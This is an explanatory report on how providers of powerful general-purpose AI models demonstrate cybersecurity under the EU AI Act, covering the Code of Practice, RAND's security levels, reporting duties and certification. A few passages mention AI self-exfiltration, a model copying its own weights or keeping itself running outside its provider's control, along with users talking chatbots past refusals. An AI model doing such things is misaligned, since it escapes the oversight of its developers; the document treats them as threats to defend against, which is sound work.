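# Certification or Code of Practice: How Providers of General-Purpose AI Models Show That They Are Secure

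## The cybersecurity duty and the ways to show it is met

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. A company that supplies one of the most powerful of these models in the EU must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and be able to demonstrate that it does. It can try to demonstrate this by signing a code of practice that the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises. It can also have independent assessors certify its security.

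The company is mostly protecting the model weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief could run it on other computers, outside the developer's usage rules and monitoring, and the developer could not recall it. Criminals might want the weights for fraud or resale, and a foreign intelligence service might want them to avoid years of research spending. Some employees are among the people best placed to steal them.

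The Commission can see little of a provider's security from outside. Providers have good reason not to publish who can log in to which server, or what an engineer can take out of the building on a laptop, because a full description of their defences would help an attacker. Having no known thefts doesn't prove much, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. The Commission therefore has to rely on what the provider tells it, what it can find out with its own powers, and what any outsiders given access by the provider report.

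### What the duty covers

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not list controls or describe the attackers the protection must stop (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The other three duties in the article are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

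The recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give more detail. They create no obligations, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The most relevant here is *Recital 115*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which lists dangers that a provider should consider: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The list covers mistakes, such as an employee uploading the weights to the wrong place, as well as deliberate attacks.

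The same recital gives examples of what to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and how to secure it (security policies, established technical solutions, and cyber and physical access controls). It makes sense to include the algorithms as well as the weights, because a rival who learns how a company trained its model can save much of the cost of building a similar one.

The wording is loose, though. Protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle, but only "if appropriate", and the measures should suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". On this reading, a provider whose model could give real help to someone building a weapon would need stronger defences than one whose model only just falls within the rules, but the legislators left it to others to work out how much stronger. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 114*, the duty is the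 same whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside an AI system or product, so a company can't escape it by selling access only through its own app.

In discussions of AI, "cybersecurity" can also refer to the risk that attackers will use advanced models. Such models can exploit vulnerabilities, create malware that adapts, and automate attacks or phishing, according to a slide presentation by Laura Jugel, a legal and policy officer at the AI Office (Jugel, in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*). Providers have to deal with that risk mainly under their duties to evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55(1)(d), the subject here, is about the model as a target of attacks.

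Cybersecurity and the prevention of misuse overlap. A user who talks a chatbot past its refusals has circumvented a safety measure, which is on recital 115's list, without stealing anything. The security commitment in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Commitment 6, is narrower. It is aimed at unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. But weak security can also undo a provider's safeguards against misuse, because someone with a stolen copy of the weights can retrain it until the refusals disappear.

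### Who has to comply, and since when

The duty falls on providers, which are companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. It applies wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. A firm that buys licences for its staff to use an existing model is not a provider.

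Changing someone else's model usually doesn't make a firm a provider either. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions about the Act, a firm becomes one only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a modification that used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm can't know or estimate the original's training computation, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

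That number comes from the test for systemic risk. Another European Commission document defines systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission must presume that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

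A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Since companies plan their computing budgets long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before a large training run begins. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it can't rely on its safeguards to do so, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still presents a risk, though a smaller one. The obligations apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider argues for an exception.

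Few companies have systemic-risk obligations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's Safety and Security chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would. A fixed threshold tends to cover more companies as training runs grow, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend it.

Two kinds of model sit awkwardly with the duty:

- **Models with public weights.** The Act relieves providers of free and open-source models of several obligations, but not if the model has systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exception at all. Yet once a company has published the weights, there is no secret left in them to protect. The Code's drafters dealt with this by ending the security commitment at publication.
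- **Models that a company has not released.** The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission does count internal use as placing on the market, at least if that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that a laboratory keeps purely for its own research may therefore fall outside the duty, even if its weights are the ones a spy would most like to have.

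The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The transitional period can also cover models released after August 2025, because the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, whatever its name. A version released in late 2026 could still have until August 2027 to comply if the provider first marketed a model from that run before August 2025. Outsiders often can't tell whether this applies, because companies seldom disclose which run a product comes from.

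The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known effect was to delay the main rules for high-risk AI systems, the Act's class for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. Those rules, in Chapter III, will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments did not change the cybersecurity duty for models, which is in Article 55 in Chapter V. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the obligations for general-purpose models were neither suspended nor deferred.

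### Codes, standards and other means

Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it meets all four of its duties, including cybersecurity. It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, comply with such a standard, or show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies adopt voluntarily. Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

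A harmonised standard is a technical standard that Europe's standards organisations write at the Commission's request. One example is a standard on small toy parts that a child might swallow. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to such a standard, a company that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authority must treat the legal requirement as met unless it can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a provider that complies with a standard on server security would still have to show that it meets its other duties.

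For models, this route has so far existed mainly in theory. Jugel's slides, made before the Code was finished, show standards being prepared for high-risk systems and the Code covering general-purpose models. If the standards organisations refuse a request from the Commission or miss its deadline, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its solution is at least equivalent.

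Alternative adequate means are any other way of convincing the Commission that the provider complies. The Act has no template for them. A provider might submit its internal security policies, the results of tests in which hired specialists tried to break into its systems, or a comparison of its controls with those in the Code.

The 2026 amendments made a small difference here. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by a formal implementing act. The amendments removed that power from Article 56(6) and left the Commission to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, grant no presumption of conformity. Although Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, providers should now be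 able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate".

Article 55(2) still uses the word "approved", although there is no approval procedure, and the recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2). The sensible reading is that a code with a positive assessment now counts as approved.

### Where certification comes in

Certification is missing from all this. It is a written statement by an independent assessor that a product, service, process or organisation meets stated requirements. For example, a licensed garage certifies that a car is roadworthy after checking its brakes and lights against a set list. A company that signs a code, by contrast, makes a promise about its own conduct, and no one has to inspect anything before it signs.

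The AI Act does address cybersecurity certificates, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 42(2) applies to systems certified under a scheme set up through the Cybersecurity Act, the EU's 2019 law on European security certification. If the Official Journal has published the reference to the scheme, authorities must presume that the system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Chapter V has no equivalent for models. The AI Act's definition of "conformity assessment" also covers only high-risk systems, as does the work of notified bodies, the assessors that national authorities designate under the Act. The Act gives no assessor the task of certifying that a model provider is secure.

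A certificate therefore has to be used in another way. Most obviously, a provider that has not signed the Code can submit one to the Commission as part of its evidence that it complies by alternative adequate means. A signatory could also use a certificate to support what it tells the AI Office about its security. If the EU publishes a harmonised standard for the cybersecurity of models, a provider could hire an assessor to certify that it complies, but the presumption would still come from complying with the standard, and the certificate would only be evidence of that compliance.

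## What the Code of Practice asks for and how the AI Office checks it

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Commitment 6 repeats the Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity protection. Protection is adequate once the systemic risks from leaks, break-ins and theft are "acceptable", which the signatory judges against criteria it has written down in advance.

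The signatory first names the attackers it means to keep out, then puts in place measures that can stop them.

### The Security Goal

Each signatory writes its own Security Goal, which states which attackers it intends to keep out. The Code requires the goal to cover at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", plus any other attackers the signatory expects given its models' current and expected capabilities.

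The Code's glossary describes a non-state external threat as a team roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. The team starts with major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. If "several months" means four, the budget comes to at most about EUR 25,000 per person per month, enough to fund a very capable criminal group. Governments can spend far more. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation.

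The insiders in the glossary include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. They also include AI models, because a model with access to sensitive systems might copy its own weights out of the company, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* predates the Code and deals mostly with human thieves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, treats self-exfiltration as a full part of the duty and extends it to a model that arranges to keep running outside the provider's controlled environment.

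Accidental leaks also count as insider threats, and they may be the best-documented way for weights to get out. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

The Code covers foreign intelligence services only as "other expected" attackers. A signatory that expects an attack from one must name it in its security goal and defend against it, while other signatories need only defend against criminals and insiders. Apart from referring to the models' capabilities, the Code doesn't say when a provider should expect an attack by a state.

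### The measures in Appendix 4

To meet its goal, a signatory has to achieve the objectives in Appendix 4 of the chapter. Each objective comes with at least one specific measure. The signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems are organised differently, but it must justify the substitute to the AI Office. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model can have lighter protection than a finished one.

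The appendix has five parts. **General security** covers precautions that any careful company would take, such as filtering email for phishing, updating software regularly and having staff log in with more than a password. Guests must use a separate network. The signatory should also adopt a "zero trust" architecture, in which being on the company's network doesn't by itself give a person or device access to anything.

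**Protection of unreleased weights** starts with a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy. Without one, a company could guard its main servers but overlook a copy that a research team made for an experiment. The signatory must control access to all these devices and set up alerts for any copying to a device it doesn't manage.

The signatory must also encrypt the weights in transit and, "as appropriate", in storage, with at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to try them all. A thief would do better to steal the key, so the Code requires the signatory to store it on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to hold secrets. The signatory has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but may do so only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

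The weights are still unencrypted while a computer is using them. To protect them then, the Code requires signatories to use confidential computing, again "as appropriate". In confidential computing, the processor keeps a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and it can prove to another computer what software is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for production.

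**Hardened interfaces** are for staff and software that need to use a model but don't need a copy of it. The signatory must explicitly authorise each of them, check the list at least every six months, and review the software for weaknesses. One suggested method is to limit how much data can leave through the interface. Frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND. Copying out one terabyte takes more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, but less than a quarter of an hour over a fast data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this method. Some thought it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

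Under the Code, signatories guard against insider threats by running background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, and by providing training in how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. They run models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to prevent self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out. They also check training data for signs of tampering, since an insider might corrupt a model rather than steal it.

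**Assurance** means checking whether the security measures work. Assurance measures include red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The signatory also periodically tests the integrity of its personnel and has a security team that watches for alerts and responds to breaches. Independent outside reviews are also included, subject to a condition.

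Appendix 4 is a minimum and has gaps. For example, it doesn't cover supply chain security, such as vetting the companies that provide a signatory's hardware and software. RAND lists supply chain attacks among nine categories of attack, and warns that strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A signatory that can't meet its Security Goal without vetting suppliers would still have to vet them, but would have to work that out for itself.

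### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the best-known security scale in this field. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class, meaning the protection a system needs against it, and described a benchmark system for each level.

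| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies | Mandatory external reviews, rewards for finding flaws |
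| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security | Elite external red team with access to design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers | Repeated attempts to extract the weights, by hand and automatically |
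| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Active search for unknown flaws |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because eight of the 38 kinds of attack are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Work on SL5 has continued, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government specifications for rooms in which officials handle intelligence and for shielding equipment against electromagnetic leaks.

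The levels are less precise than they look in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

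### From a fixed level to a self-set goal

The AI Office picked independent experts with no financial interests in the matter as the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code. They ran four working groups, three of which dealt with safety and security. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops with providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The Commission presented the third draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act required the final version by 2 May, but it came out on 10 July.

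The third draft required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", using state-of-the-art measures against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. They then had to meet higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as specified in the detailed measures.

The final text does not require a particular security level. It still mentions RAND's report in its reporting rules, which require signatories to explain how far their measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

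This changed the minimum requirement less than it might seem. Every Security Goal must cover professional criminals and insiders, who are close to the attackers that define SL3. The third draft also allowed an "equivalent" to SL3, so companies could already take a different approach. A signatory can still commit to SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes this commitment in its August version. A developer that follows it must meet the SL3 goal before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no more than the cost of human experts. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the measures may not be enough.

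The Code no longer mentions SL4 or SL5, so a signatory whose model would be very valuable to a foreign military has to decide for itself whether it expects a state to attack. Admitting that it does would make its security more expensive.

RAND had described this problem a year earlier. General security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This makes it easier to tailor security to an organisation's needs, but without some other means of calibration, different organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND thought this was reasonable, and perhaps even beneficial, where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a challenge where one company's poor security can hurt everyone else. That wider harm is why the AI Act has a cybersecurity duty for these models.

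The final version has some advantages. Fixed lists go out of date, and a company working through somebody else's list may neglect weaknesses specific to its own systems, a risk that RAND also acknowledges. The benchmark would have been an odd minimum for an EU code, since its own publisher did not regard it as a complete standard and experts still disputed it. A self-set goal can also rise with a model's capabilities without an amendment to the Code.

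The main drawback of letting each signatory set its own security goal is that signatories become harder to compare. If they all had to meet SL3, the AI Office could ask each of them the same questions and compare the answers. Instead, each company states its goal in its own words, and the AI Office must decide whether that goal is high enough before it can consider whether the company meets it. The drafters could have let signatories choose their goals and still made those goals comparable by requiring each signatory to state its goal as a RAND level or explain why it couldn't. The reporting rule is close to this, but a signatory can satisfy it by comparing itself with another standard.

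The final version also covers less. Besides the weights, the third draft protected "associated assets", meaning any information critical to training a model, such as training data, code and algorithmic insights (techniques that make models better or cheaper to train). The specific protections against theft in the final Appendix 4 are for weights. But the general measures, such as secure logins, protect a company's other files to some extent, and recital 115 of the Act still lists algorithms among the things to secure.

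These insights are valuable to a thief because they reduce the computation needed to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the five levels to them, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years' worth of insights could save a thief roughly seven-eighths of the computation. A thief who steals the methods can also go on to train their own models, whereas one who steals a model has only that model.

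The drafters may have had a practical reason for leaving insights out. A company can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to obtain them. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know the whole picture. At the higher levels, this would change researchers' daily work. Still, they regard the measures at the two lowest levels as basic hygiene that most companies could introduce quickly, so the Code could have asked for at least those.

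### When a better open model comes out

Under Commitment 6, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with downloadable weights. For other models, the commitment ends when the weights become public or the signatory securely deletes them.

Suppose a company releases a closed model, C, in January, and another company publishes the weights of a better model, O, in June. A criminal who would have had to break into a data centre to get C can now download O for free. Guarding C would then do little to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that a developer's access controls and monitoring also become ineffective once weights are public.

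On the natural reading, C becomes exempt in June. But the Code doesn't specify whether "capabilities" means an overall average, every capability, or the ones that matter for systemic risk. Suppose O scores 80 on programming tests and 50 on biology tests, while C scores 70 and 60. O is the better model for most users, but a thief who wants help with a pathogen would still prefer C. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the best reading is probably that C stays protected as long as it is ahead on any dangerous capability, though a signatory that wanted to save money could read it differently.

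Elsewhere, the chapter includes a test for comparing models. A signatory may skip some evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has already assessed. The model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the signatory must allow a safety margin where it lacks information about the reference model. The security exemption has no comparable test, even though a mistake there is harder to correct because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

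The glossary defines "model" in this comparison as a single version. If the company improves C in August so that it overtakes O, the new version needs protection even though the January version doesn't. The two versions probably share servers, staff and passwords, so a company that relaxed its security in June would have to restore it in August, and could not be sure that nobody had got in meanwhile. That alone is a good reason not to use the exemption for a model that is still under development.

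The exemption also covers more than its reasoning supports. It removes Appendix 4's protections against sabotage along with those against theft, although an insider who tampers with C can harm everyone who uses it, whatever other models are available. The Code also requires only that the better model's weights are publicly available for download, not that their owner published them. If O's weights had leaked, C would still be exempt, and O would lose the Code's protection too.

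How many models qualify for the exemption depends on how close open models are to closed ones in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average. The exemption therefore mostly concerns older or weaker closed models, and the newest ones from the leading companies are unlikely to benefit for long, if at all. It also covers open-weight developers before they publish, so a company does not have to protect the weights of a model weaker than the best open one in the weeks before releasing it.

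A signatory does not have to tell the AI Office on the day it starts to rely on the exemption. It must keep its general risk assessment up to date, but it can argue that the theft of C no longer adds any risk. It is still bound by Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which has no exemption for overtaken models, and C remains a model with systemic risk unless the Commission decides otherwise. The protection that counts as "adequate" for C may well be modest by then, but the Act still requires some.

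### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office checks signatories mainly by reading the documents they send, chiefly the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, including which security measures it will need as its models reach higher capability levels. The Model Report covers a particular model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable.

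The part of the Model Report on security must contain:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures the signatory has implemented;
- an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they align with relevant standards or guidance;
- a justification for each substitute for a listed measure;
- any available reports from independent external security reviews.

Signatories send the Framework unredacted, and the Model Report too, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. That exception could matter for a company that does classified work for a government, since such laws would likely cover the details of how it defends itself against foreign spies. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their Model Reports.

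To see how the deadlines work, suppose a signatory notifies the Commission on Monday 1 February 2027 that it will have its first model with systemic risk. It wants to release the model on Monday 3 May.

| Date | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Approve the Framework, within four weeks of the notification (and at least two weeks before the release) |
| 8 March | Have given the AI Office access to the Framework, within five business days of its approval |
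| 3 May | Release the model and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 24 May | Latest date for the full Model Report if the signatory uses the permitted delay of 15 business days |
| Early November | Update the Model Report, if the model is still among the signatory's most capable |
| 3 May 2028 | Assess the Framework again, if nothing has required it earlier |

A signatory can use the 15-business-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must send an interim report immediately. That report must explain why the signatory decided to go ahead and how the model changes the general picture of systemic risk, but it doesn't have to describe the security measures. The model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the signatory protects it.

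A signatory also has to update the Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. If the reason is the company's own change to the model, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month. The first exception is strange for security, because attackers' methods may improve a great deal in six months even if the model stays the same.

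The yearly assessment of the Framework is more useful here, because the signatory has to check whether it has followed its own rules, record where it hasn't and why, and plan how to fix that. For example, a company that promised to keep a full registry of copies of its model weights would have to record that it had found copies missing from the registry. A signatory also has to do the assessment early if its security has become materially less effective.

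Signatories must report theft faster. If a model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the model or an intruder copying out the weights, the signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The glossary's definition of such copying also covers "associated assets", which seems to be a remnant of the broader protection in the third draft. A signatory may therefore have to report the theft of training code, although the Code doesn't list specific measures to prevent it.

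From this, an official can tell whether the Security Goal names the attackers it has to name and whether the company has dealt with each item in Appendix 4. The official can also compare parts of the same report. For example, if a company writes that its model could considerably help an expert build a biological weapon, but that it doesn't expect any state to want the model, the AI Office can ask it to explain the apparent inconsistency.

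The AI Office can't tell from the documents whether the measures work. If a report describes an excellent registry that omits the copy on a forgotten server, the official reading it would have no way of knowing. The Code does not provide for regular visits or technical tests by the AI Office. However, signatories must keep records of their measures and key decisions and provide them on request, and the AI Office has separate powers under the Act to demand more.

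The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this because it limits how far outsiders can examine companies' practices. The criticism is stronger for safety evaluations than for security measures, which companies have good reasons to keep confidential. But a company could publish the class of attackers it defends against without helping any of them, and the Code doesn't require this.

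### Who decides when outsiders must look

Appendix 4.5 provides for "regular independent external security reviews", which could find a forgotten server. The reviewers must not depend on the signatory financially or otherwise and must be free from its control. But the reviews are meant to provide outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory has to arrange them only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

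The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a signatory's own security expertise is inadequate. At first it can only be the signatory, which knows its staff and has to decide whether to hire a reviewer long before the AI Office reads anything. But judging one's own security expertise takes some security expertise, so the companies that most need a reviewer may be the least likely to notice. A company that does notice has to admit to the AI Office, at least by implication, that its own team wasn't good enough.

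The AI Office can disagree with a signatory that considers its experts adequate, but it has little evidence to judge by. The signatory hasn't departed from a listed measure, because the condition for that measure was never met, so it doesn't have to provide the justification that a substitute would require. It only has to submit "any available" reports from outside reviewers, and there are none if it never hired any. Even if reports exist, they may not reach the AI Office, since signatories provide them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company could agree with its reviewer in advance to keep the findings secret.

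The rule for testing what models can do is much stricter and makes independent outside evaluators the default. A signatory may do without them only if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It must explain in the Model Report which exception applies. The drafters could have used the same arrangement for security reviews.

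RAND's benchmarks are stricter too. They require external reviews from SL2, the level meant to stop moderately determined professionals. At SL3, a company needs an elite external red team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and instructions to test what an insider could do. A signatory could therefore set itself a goal that corresponds to SL3 but have no outside tests, which would fall short of RAND's SL2.

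One argument for the Code's rule is that the biggest AI companies employ security teams that few consultants could match. Every reviewer who learns how the defences work is also another person who could be bribed or hacked, so a mediocre review might do such a company more harm than good.

But companies need outside reviews for more than expertise. Even an excellent team can have blind spots about a system it built, and its members may hesitate to tell management that a product launch should wait. RAND mentions intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite having plenty of experts and investing heavily in security. Because the Code requires outside reviews only when a company lacks expertise, it leaves out the companies with the best experts, which in most cases also have the models most worth stealing.

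Appendix 4.5 also includes checks that apply regardless of what the signatory thinks of its own staff. The signatory must arrange frequent red-teaming and reward members of the public who find flaws in its public-facing systems, though again both are required only "as appropriate". The red team can consist of employees, and the public can't access the internal systems that hold the weights.

The AI Office could narrow the gap without a new code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, so the Office could publish criteria for adequate expertise, or state that a company that expects attacks by states should always have outside reviews. It could also raise the matter in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code consistently and which the AI Office chairs, according to the European Commission.

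## What a cybersecurity certificate covers and how it is awarded

Under the Code, a signatory mostly decides for itself whether outsiders examine its security, but an outside assessor issues a certificate only after finishing an examination. That examination may cover a single chip, a company's internal rules or a year of its access records, and companies call themselves "certified" after any of these.

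An EU cybersecurity certificate attests that a product, service or process meets the requirements of a scheme set up under the Cybersecurity Act. The first such scheme, the EUCC, applies to products and uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. A management-system certificate is an auditor's confirmation that a company organises some area of its work as an international standard prescribes. The best-known of these standards are ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001, for AI. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. It isn't strictly a certificate, but companies often advertise it as one.

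| | EUCC certificate | ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A product, such as a chip or a firewall | The company's way of managing security or AI, within a scope it chooses | The controls of a system that the company describes |
| Who examines it | A testing laboratory, then a separate certification body | A private certification body | An independent accounting firm |
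| Against what | The Common Criteria and the product's own list of security claims | The standard | Criteria from the American accountants' institute |
| For how long | Normally up to five years | Three years, with an audit every year | A date or period in the past |
| How it ends early | Suspension or withdrawal, for example if the product no longer conforms | Suspension or withdrawal, for example if the company refuses an audit | It normally doesn't; the firm gives a critical opinion instead |

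### Basic, substantial and high

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) allows each scheme to offer one or more of three assurance levels. The scheme's authors have to match the level to the risk of the intended use, meaning how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. Each level sets a minimum for the assessor's work:

- **Basic.** The assessor has to review at least the technical documentation. The aim is to minimise known basic risks.
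- **Substantial.** The assessor checks that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether its security functions work properly. The aim is to withstand attackers with "limited skills and resources".
- **High.** The assessor does all of this and also carries out penetration testing, which means trying to break in as a skilled attacker would. The aim is to withstand state-of-the-art attacks by people with "significant skills and resources".

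A company may assess itself only at the basic level, and only if the scheme allows it. It then issues an "EU statement of conformity", takes responsibility for its accuracy, and keeps the evidence available for the national cybersecurity certification authority, the public body that supervises certificates in each member state. The EUCC has no basic level and does not allow self-assessment.

The level also affects who issues the certificate. Basic and substantial certificates normally come from a conformity assessment body, which a national accreditation body has accredited for at most five years. High certificates come from the national authority itself, or from a conformity assessment body if the authority has delegated the task to it or approves each certificate. The government therefore has a say in who gets a high certificate, unlike with an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report.

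None of these levels matches the Code's Security Goal exactly. Even the minimum goal includes keeping out a well-funded team of professional hackers, whose abilities are well beyond "limited skills and resources". A certificate meant to show that a provider can do this would have to be at the high level, which requires the assessor to carry out penetration testing.

An assurance level indicates how thoroughly someone has examined a product. The Act states that the level "does not measure the security" of the product. A simple, well-made device certified at the basic level may be harder to break into than a complicated one certified at the high level, although a buyer has less evidence of its security.

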